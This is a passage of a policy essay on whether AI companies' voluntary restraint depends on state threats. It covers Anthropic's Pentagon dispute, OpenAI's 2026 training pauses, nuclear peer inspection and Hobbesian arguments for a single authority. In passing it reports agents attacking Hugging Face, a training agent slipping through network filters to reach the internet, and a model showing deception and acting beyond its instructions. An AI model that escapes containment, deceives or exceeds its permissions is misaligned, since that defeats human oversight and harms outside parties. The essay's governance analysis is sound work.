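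It also treated the two companies unequally. Anthropic lost sales from models it had already released, while its rivals could keep selling theirs. If a company thinks it might be the only one to suffer, it has less reason to tell the government early about a worrying result.

### When the state pushed for fewer limits

Anthropic had already been in a much more hostile dispute with the same government. It had a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, under terms that didn't allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use.

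On 24 February, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to agree. Officials threatened to force it to co-operate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. They also threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage American systems. Dario Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential.

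On the 27th, shortly before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation after the deadline passed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours.

Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. She found that Anthropic could probably show that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. But on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the government's control over military purchasing during a conflict than to Anthropic's likely financial losses.

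The department had a reasonable argument about the contract. A private company has no democratic mandate to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, and a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. But the designation went well beyond changing suppliers, because it also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

This threat was conditional, but it penalized restraint. Suppose, reversing the earlier example, that keeping a promise raises the chance of the penalty from 10% to 50%. A company that keeps its promise then faces an expected penalty that is 40 higher. Since keeping the promise also costs 30, the company will do so only if it gains at least 70 in other ways, such as through the trust of its staff and customers.

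Anthropic kept its limits on military use, which is some of the best evidence that a company can keep a costly promise without a threat of regulation. In the same week, it gave up its promise to pause, though no official had asked it to. The most likely explanation is that the two promises affected its competitive position differently. Refusing some military uses lost it government business, but a pause could have made it fall behind the frontier. Its leaders may also have cared more about surveillance and weapons, and one company's decisions can't show which reason mattered more.

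The dispute also weakens the idea that more state power means more safety. The federal government was trying to loosen Anthropic's limits in February and to restrict its models in June. State law wouldn't have helped Anthropic much, since SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The courts helped more, by giving the company a way to defend its own rules against the government. Vincent Ostrom had this kind of support in mind when he described officials who can block one another.

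### The argument over rule by threat

Legal scholars were debating whether governments should rule by threat long before the events of 2026. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argued that a threat can be better than a binding rule when an industry is new and changing fast. If regulators write a rule too early, they may lock a bad guess into law for years, but if they do nothing, they lose influence just as the industry takes shape. A warning can influence companies immediately and is easy to revise. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in settled industries.

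His main example was a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to let customers use any application they liked. When a small telephone company called Madison River allegedly blocked internet calls, the FCC opened an investigation, and the company soon agreed to stop and paid $15,000.

In *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, Brito argued that this example showed what was wrong with Wu's argument. Powell had issued what amounted to a law without consulting anyone, and Madison River never admitted that the FCC had authority over the matter. Courts later found that the FCC lacked the power to impose rules like Powell's. Brito also argued that regulators always have options besides a permanent rule or doing nothing, such as investigating, holding workshops or passing an emergency rule. He said that threats let them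 skip the procedures that would expose their mistakes, and described a toy manufacturer that went out of business after threats from a safety agency.

Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions very well. SB 53 shows the danger of writing a guess into law. Its threshold of 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with less computing power, so the law requires a state department to recommend updates every year from 2027. Brito's alternatives are also less convincing for AI than for internet calls, because a laboratory could release several new models before an investigation finished.

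But Wu's defence doesn't cover what the federal government did in June. By Brito's account, Wu defended threats that specify the behaviour regulators want, and a company can't follow a framework that nobody has published. The government also went beyond a warning by forcing Anthropic to withdraw its models. Brito's worry about unchecked power seems much more justified here, particularly because the same administration had tried to punish Anthropic three months earlier.

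In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) focused more on how hard regulatory threats are to see than on whether they are good or bad. He defined a regulatory threat as any statement or action by which officials with power over a company express or imply that they want it to behave differently, even if they never mention a penalty. He classified threats as public or private, and as formal or informal. A hearing in Congress is public and formal, while a phone call to a chief executive is private and informal, and outsiders will probably never learn of it.

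He also explained why courts rarely deal with such threats. American judges try to separate lawful persuasion from unlawful coercion, but they can do so only if somebody sues. Companies that depend on officials usually prefer to comply, so Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department was a rare exception. The request to limit GPT-5.6 is closer to the usual pattern, since the public learned of it through leaks to the press.

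Hidden threats also make it hard to tell whether voluntary commitments depend on the state. If a company restrains itself while officials publicly oppose regulation, its restraint looks independent, but officials may have asked for it privately. A private request probably doesn't explain the protections Anthropic added in May 2025, since its own policy already required them. It is a more plausible explanation for anything companies have done since June 2026, when federal officials began privately asking for changes.

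Álvarez Ugarte proposes making routine contacts between officials and companies more transparent, without banning threats. For frontier AI, the government could publish each request to delay or limit a model, along with its reasons, once the security risk has passed. Developers would then learn which precautions satisfy officials, and careful companies would have a better chance of avoiding the next intervention.

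## Can other pressures replace a state threat?

Other pressures can replace a state threat for some kinds of restraint, mostly when a company fears damage from its own models. In August and September 2026 OpenAI announced two pauses in training its most capable models and then shelved a model it had planned to release in October. No official is known to have ordered any of these steps. But each pause lasted about two weeks or less, and much of what OpenAI had to fear came from courts and governments.

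### Four substitutes for a threatening state

In many countries the government is too weak to threaten anyone with regulation. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argued that governance can still work there because other pressures can replace the shadow of hierarchy. Börzel described four of these pressures in her 2012 paper.

Companies may fear having no order at all, which she called the "shadow of anarchy". A company may provide a public good itself if it needs that good to make a profit and the government can't provide it. Multinational companies in South Africa invested heavily in fighting HIV/AIDS because the public health system couldn't cope with it. They paid for health care and education, first for their workers and then for the workers' families and the surrounding communities.

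The threat of regulation can also come from foreign states. A company's home country may hold it to environmental or other standards wherever it operates, much as the EU can now fine American AI developers.

Companies lose business for bad conduct when customers care about it. Campaigners can damage a company that has a brand to protect. Some companies respond by imposing standards on their suppliers or by lobbying for stricter laws that keep competitors out.

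Finally, community norms can put pressure on companies. South African mining companies pressed one another to behave well because one company's misconduct could lower share prices across the industry. In the Niger Delta, local people joined international campaigners in denouncing Shell over pollution and human rights. Shell then embraced corporate social responsibility, though Börzel noted that people still disputed how well it complied there.

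Börzel added that these pressures still rely on a functioning state somewhere, even if it is foreign. Campaigns against a brand work best on companies that sell to consumers in stable democracies, and local communities get further when foreign governments take up their complaints. Fear of disorder is a partial exception because it comes from the absence of a state. But Börzel thought it mainly gets companies to start helping, while foreign law makes them keep their promises.

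The South African example only partly fits AI. A mining company benefits from treating its workers for HIV even if other companies do nothing. An AI company also benefits from keeping its own models inside their test environments, but its caution won't protect it from a rival's accident. Fear of disorder should therefore lead AI companies to secure their own laboratories and ask someone else to slow the race.

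### How nuclear operators policed one another

American nuclear power is the best industrial example of companies restraining one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant.

INPO's teams include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. The teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives learn one another's at a private meeting, where a low grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

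The Price-Anderson Act gave operators a further stake in one another's safety. Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, explains that each operator had to buy as much private insurance as it could get, from a pool of insurers with good reason to monitor the risk. If a major accident cost more than this insurance covered, every operator had to help pay. But Congress had introduced these shared payments in 1975, and the operators didn't create INPO until after the accident four years later. The payments were then only $5 million per reactor, so the fear that another accident could end the whole industry was probably a much stronger motive.

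INPO operated alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the chairman and president soon left. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, concluded that its influence depended heavily on the regulator in the background.

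Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after Three Mile Island. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC tightened its rules during the same years, so nobody can say how much. Peer inspection also has limits. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which both INPO and the NRC had missed.

AI companies would find this harder to copy because they sell to the same customers and have trade secrets to protect. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they could share what they learned about safety without helping a competitor.

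*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) compared nuclear power with aviation and found that industry groups had been key to improving safety in both. It made five recommendations to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators, so its proposals included a role for government.

Aviation also shows that a state can encourage people to report their mistakes by promising not to punish them. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports promptly. Pilots value this waiver only because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. Voluntary standards can still come before state rules. Wildeford points out that early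 airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily through their associations, and that these later became the foundation of FAA rules.

### Customers, insurers and lawsuits

Customers have put little visible pressure on AI companies to be careful. In September 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its new Astra model had left the company short of computing power. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. People stop paying for a model that does their work badly, but they have less reason to care if it harms somebody else.

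Businesses that trust a model with their own data may be more demanding. But RAND questioned whether self-regulation would be enough for AI security, because companies face competitive pressure and take inconsistent approaches.

Insurers could in principle do for AI what they did for nuclear power, by charging careless developers more or requiring inspections. But an insurer can also refuse to cover the risk, and then it has no reason to inspect. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes how unpredictable court awards caused a panic in the American insurance market in the 1980s. Vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and towns struggled to get affordable cover. The same may be happening with AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG, had asked American regulators for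 permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Nuclear insurance avoided this problem because the law required operators to buy cover and capped their liability.

Lawsuits have a better record. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls. Bad publicity surely contributed, but the suit turned a general worry about chatbots into a specific claim for damages.

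Ball wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute a company's liability if one of its models escaped from a test environment and began defrauding strangers. Something close to this happened to Hugging Face. Ball thought liability made much less sense when a customer misuses a model, since nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines. He added that most injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, so judges seldom establish what a company did wrong.

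Secrecy makes this worse. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers reveal too little about their safety measures and tests for anyone to verify their claims easily or to establish who is liable after an accident. It proposes thorough safety documentation, drawing on practices in nuclear energy, aviation software and health care. Even with perfect records, a company can't pay more than it is worth, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its value than one that would only just bankrupt it.

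### Investors, staff and outside evaluators

Investors want AI companies to avoid scandals, but they also want new models to sell well. Securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue if the company misleads them. These rules discourage a company from lying about a dangerous model, but they don't discourage it from building the model.

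The events of August 2026 suggest that pressure from investors wasn't the deciding factor. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI announced a pause, but Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Staff have more obvious leverage, because a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Axios listed four senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including its heads of safety systems and ethics. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, said that more researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused. He was guessing, but OpenAI's managers probably did worry about losing more researchers. Resignations and public warnings from former researchers also preceded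 a staff meeting at which Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rival companies.

Researchers can put pressure on their employers by threatening to resign, with little help from the state, although laws that protect whistleblowers make it safer to speak up. The threat works better than resigning itself, because once the most worried researchers have gone, those who remain may be less inclined to object.

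Outside evaluators can embarrass a company with evidence, but only if the company gives them access to it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR (2026) thanked the company for sharing broader datasets, which it believed had greatly strengthened the report. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the report would have been weaker if it had shared less, whereas NRC inspectors don't need a nuclear plant's goodwill to get access.

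### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI had already restricted one model before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. The model could work on hard problems for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company suspended internal access to the model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed.

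After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. For two weeks, it also did no reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued.

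OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring a model took roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff must now immediately pause the training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This rule makes it easier to stop in future, because nobody has to argue for a pause while a deadline approaches.

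OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability. This was the first test of its 2025 promise to halt development at that level. The company suspended much of its work on Astra until it could move it to more secure systems. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the document that contained the promise.

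On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days with stronger safeguards, so the promise had led to real precautions but not to a long halt.

The next pause followed another failure on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped this run, then all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI's written safety argument had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October, according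 to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety chief Saachi Jain said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

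This counts against the prediction that companies stop holding back finished models before they give up anything else. OpenAI had weakened its written promise in 2025, yet it held back a model despite close competition. However, it was already selling an earlier Astra model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Holding the model back lost it some sales and time, but it didn't have to fall far behind.

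### Did OpenAI pause because of the state?

The pauses can't show what a company does without a state threat, because OpenAI faced threats from Washington, Brussels and California. OpenAI's framework for meeting its legal duties covered some models used only inside the company, if the danger was that they might get around human oversight. OpenAI also confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

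These threats still don't explain the pauses very well. The federal government had concentrated on powerful models that were released or about to be, not on faulty network filters in a training run. Anthropic also faced the same government but didn't pause in August. The clearest difference between the companies was that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, whereas Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to outside systems after the company mistakenly connected them to the internet. OpenAI was also losing senior safety staff.

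The most likely explanation is that OpenAI feared what its own models might do next. That fear overlaps with fear of the state, because another attack could have led to lawsuits and new laws as well as direct damage. Officials may also have privately asked for a pause. But on the public evidence, OpenAI did more than any government had asked.

OpenAI's restraint was also brief, which makes sense if its rivals kept working. Suppose a company gets 25 in private benefits from pausing, such as keeping its staff and avoiding an accident, and loses 10 for each week that its rivals keep working. It will pause for two weeks but not three. If its rivals pause too and it loses only 2 a week, it can pause for twelve weeks without any threat from a state.

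OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company was publicly appealing for a slowdown by 9 September. Two days later, news emerged that Altman had discussed a joint pause, though Siddiqui thought agreement with competitors might be difficult. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

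In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. OpenAI also warned that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. Its own pauses had shown that it could hold back alone for a few weeks, and it was now asking for rules that would let it wait longer.

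### Private regulators with a public reward

Ball proposed a way to organise such rules without a single regulator. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and inspection methods, and AI developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that joined and met the body's standards would get a legal safe harbour, so people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages under ordinary injury law.

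The private bodies would oversee whole companies rather than particular models. This would cover models used only inside a laboratory and avoid legal thresholds that go out of date as training methods change. Competition between the bodies would show which methods of oversight work best. Ball thought a central regulator would adapt too slowly.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body, which would give the bodies a reason to relax their standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had a similar reason to please the banks that paid them. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, and the government would oversee the bodies it authorised, but the safeguards would depend on how well officials applied them.

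The arrangement would be polycentric but would still depend on the state. A safe harbour is worth having only if a developer would otherwise have reason to fear a lawsuit, so a state that abolished liability would remove the reason to join. The safe harbour also wouldn't protect a developer whose own agents attacked another company, and it would matter little to one that expected to win every case anyway.

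### Which pressures need a state

The table gives a rough judgement of how each pressure has affected frontier AI and how much it relies on a state.

| Pressure | Effect on AI companies so far | What it needs from a state |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of their own accidents | Probably the main cause of OpenAI's pauses | Nothing for the direct damage, though courts and regulators add to the cost |
| Staff who may resign | Probably contributed to the August pause | Very little, though whistleblower laws help |
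| Customers | Little sign that the Hugging Face attack reduced demand | Very little |
| Outside evaluators | Thorough work when companies co-operate | A right of entry when they don't |
| Investors | Unclear, with reasons to want both caution and speed | Securities law |
| Lawsuits | Helped to bring about parental controls | Courts, and laws that assign liability |
| Insurers | Some have tried to avoid AI risks | Compulsory cover and predictable liability |

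The pressures that depend least on a state are hard to direct. Nobody can tell researchers when to resign, and a company may not fear an accident until it has had one. Lawsuits and compulsory insurance are easier to design in advance, but both require a state.

### Risks that none of these pressures reaches

None of these pressures has yet made rival companies slow down together. A company can reduce the chance that its own model escapes, but staff, customers and insurers can't make its competitors do the same. A danger from the pace of the whole industry therefore remains even if every company sensibly fears its own accidents.

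Models whose weights anyone can download are also largely beyond the reach of these pressures. Their developers may care about reputation, but they can't monitor or switch off a copy running on somebody else's computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen relied on technology that big commercial providers already had in production, but they worked well only if whoever ran the model co-operated and the users weren't especially skilled. Further training could also remove safeguards built into the model.

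Ansari found that none of the twenty methods was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. Such a state has no customers or shareholders, and it can forbid its researchers to speak. It is also the only body that could have threatened regulation in its own country.

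## If self-governance needs the state, does the case for a single authority win?

Even if voluntary restraint depends on the state, it need not depend on a single authority. Courts, legislatures and regulators in different places can each threaten a company without any of them controlling the others. The case for one authority therefore also has to assume that divided powers fail when the danger is serious. That assumption is somewhat plausible for AI, mainly because companies move much faster than governments. But a truly single authority would have to stand above the United States and China, which is an awkward consequence for the argument.

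### The argument from Hobbes

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, Thomas Hobbes argued that people could escape constant fear of one another only by submitting to a sovereign, either a king or an assembly. In her Nobel lecture, Elinor Ostrom cited him as a source of the later belief that public goods require one government to impose rules and taxes. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

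1. Companies will break their promises to hold back dangerous AI unless somebody can enforce them.
2. Where many independent centres do keep order, a state behind them is doing the enforcing.
3. One authority should therefore control dangerous AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two steps. Every house on a street needs a roof, but that doesn't mean one roof must cover them all. Hobbes's answer was that divided powers destroy each other, and he blamed the civil war on a widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared power. He also thought that nobody could limit a sovereign by law, because whoever judged whether the sovereign had broken the law would become the real sovereign. Limiting that judge would take another judge, and so on without end.

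"Control" is also ambiguous. It could mean setting rules for every developer or owning the most powerful models, as a government would if it ran the only frontier laboratory. Hobbes's argument is about making people keep their agreements with each other, so at most it supports a single rule-maker.

### Do unenforced promises always fail?

The first step is too broad. Students in the experiments by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner kept many agreements that nothing enforced, and Anthropic kept its limits on military use while the government was punishing it for them. Hobbes made the narrower claim that whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other party will follow. An AI company that pauses before its rivals is in this position.

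Pausing first is less risky for a company if it limits how long it waits for others. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a leading laboratory stop capabilities research, move the staff to safety and product work, and start training again if nobody else pauses. He argued that persuading companies to promise to pause if others do isn't necessarily easier, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which companies seldom do.

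Irving's plan might start an agreement, but it gives rivals no reason to stay in one. Short delays also achieve little on their own. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. So the first step looks right about long pauses that require large sacrifices, but wrong about many promises that require smaller ones.

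The second step is not true in general, because the farmers of Törbel and the fishers of Alanya enforced their own rules. It is closer to true for AI, where companies can't see what their rivals are training and have no accepted way to punish them.

### One threat or several

In *The Political Theory of a Compound Republic* (1971), Vincent Ostrom drew on the *Federalist* essays, written to defend the American constitution, to argue that officials can check one another, so there need not be a final authority whom nobody can judge. A court can strike down an agency's order, for example, while legislators can rewrite the statute the court relied on, and voters can remove the legislators. This works only if officials are willing to use their powers against each other, which they may not be when one party controls most of the offices.

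Dividing power can strengthen or weaken the threat to companies, depending on how the division works. Suppose an authority has a 50% chance of penalising a company that breaks a promise, and a 10% chance of wrongly penalising one that keeps it. The table compares this authority with two like it that decide independently. The last column shows a company's incentive to keep its promise.

| Arrangement | Penalty if the company breaks its promise | Penalty if it keeps its promise | Difference |
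|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Two authorities, either can act | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Two authorities, both must agree | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| One authority, which the company has won over | 0% | 0% | None |
| Two authorities, either can act, the company has won over one | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

Two authorities that can act separately deter companies more than a single authority does, because a company that wins over one still has to worry about the other. If the two must agree before acting, they deter less than a single authority would, and Hobbes's objection to dividing power is right only in that case.

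The separate authorities also mistakenly penalise a careful company almost twice as often, which is a fair part of the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. And real authorities aren't fully independent, so a single lobbying campaign, or a federal law that displaced state laws, could weaken many of them at once.

### How strong should the threat be?

Börzel's "medium" shadow of hierarchy requires a state that is strong enough to threaten companies but still needs their cooperation. The weaker the state, the more it needs others to govern in its place, but the less likely they are to do so.

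Governments are probably a long way from that upper limit in AI. A government may have the legal power to close a laboratory but not know what is happening inside it, and most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. Börzel noted that private organisations help identify problems and suggest workable solutions, and that they accept decisions more readily when they have a say in them. A regulator that only gave orders would lose some of that help.

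Nobody can measure whether a state's strength is "medium", so after any failure it is easy to say that the state was too strong or too weak. The difference column in the table gives a more precise test. By that test, even a very powerful state could reward restraint if officials predictably left careful companies alone.

That kind of predictability comes from law, so limits on officials can make a threat more effective. Börzel also warned against building up states without strengthening democracy and the rule of law. Even for countries with weak governments, she argued that the challenge was to create an order of "shared and divided statehood", and that the lack of one exclusive authority was not the problem. But the Hobbesian replies are strongest for technology that could cause a catastrophe within months, which she wasn't writing about.

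### Blocked, too slow or played off

Divided governments often deadlock, which leaves existing law in place. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (September 2026) described the industry's increasingly urgent warnings as running into political intransigence in Washington. An American company may generally train a model unless somebody stops it, so deadlock favours the company. If legislators agreed just once to make developers wait or get permission first by default, later deadlocks would favour caution.

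The objection that governments are slow is harder to answer. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would act too late to prevent that.

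A single authority isn't necessarily fast, though. The Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June because it already had powers over exports, even though it had no general control over AI. Legislators can give one agency the power to stop a dangerous training run immediately and let a court review the decision afterwards. Hobbes is still partly right, because in an emergency somebody has to be able to act before everyone agrees.

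Companies can also play governments off against each other, for example by threatening to move. This works badly against a law like the EU's AI Act, which covers everyone who sells in a large market. It works better when a company uses a model only in its own laboratory, because it could move the model to a more lenient country. A national inspectorate with the right to enter laboratories would help with models inside the country, but it couldn't follow them abroad.

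There is therefore a strong case for giving an agency emergency powers and a right of entry, but a much weaker one for abolishing every other check. Without independent courts, Anthropic would have had no one to appeal to in its dispute with the Defense Department.

### What companies and their staff asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

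The signatories evidently doubted that companies could slow down together without help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their employers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, though all would gain if everyone cooperated. But the signatories asked for tools, and didn't say that their employers would behave only under threat. The pumpers of southern California needed a similar mixture of help and compulsion.

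Amodei's essay in September divided the work into three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which he thought would be "legally challenging" without government support. The third was for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. So he believed that, on its own, a company could open itself to inspection but could not set the pace for the industry.

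He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Karpf is right that an evaluator can't make a company do anything. But evaluators could show rivals whether a company is keeping its promises, and rivals need to know that before they can safely make promises of their own.

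At the end of September, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which they agreed to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for frontier developers. They would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever stronger versions of themselves without human understanding.

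Anthropic said it would try a 14-day waiting period by itself. That is less than a quarter of the shorter period Amodei wanted the law to impose, and the gap roughly indicates how far he thinks one company can go alone. Lifland estimated that the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Anthropic's version would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain.

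VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He still thinks voluntary action matters. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" may spread practices that attract staff, but it is less likely to spread a long pause.

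The proposals would create strong central powers without a single authority. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, said that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. He also wanted decisions to block a model to follow a defined procedure so that they wouldn't be secret or arbitrary. Lifland supported the power to block models but doubted that anybody could avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

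### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to its own advantage. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many companies that make small custom models can't. Exempting companies with low revenue should help, though according to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

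The objection is weaker if the duties apply only to frontier developers, as several of Amodei's do. But then the law might not cover smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which also worry safety advocates. Amodei's support for state laws and lawsuits doesn't look like an attempt to escape control, although a large company can cope with many sets of rules more easily than a small one.

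Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was just as suspicious of Amodei but drew a different conclusion. He questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. His argument and Sacks's both give reasons to check what a proposed rule would do instead of trusting the company that proposed it. They don't favour a single regulator, because a company would gain more by capturing it than by capturing one of several.

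Companies have also kept working on voluntary limits while asking for laws. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory wouldn't cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but thought the measure had drawbacks. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a company could presumably make its models more capable while staying under the limit. If rivals adopted matching limits, that would be polycentric adjustment of the kind Vincent Ostrom described, but nothing in the proposal would stop a company from leaving.

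### Who could threaten a government?

Hobbes observed that kings faced each other like gladiators, with their weapons pointed and no authority above them. He didn't conclude that the world needed one sovereign, because he thought people could still work in reasonable safety under their separate rulers. His reason is less reassuring for AI if a system that escapes control in one country can do damage everywhere.

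Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. If Lifland is right, even complete control by the US government wouldn't be enough. A single enforcer would then have to be a world authority, created by governments that don't trust each other.

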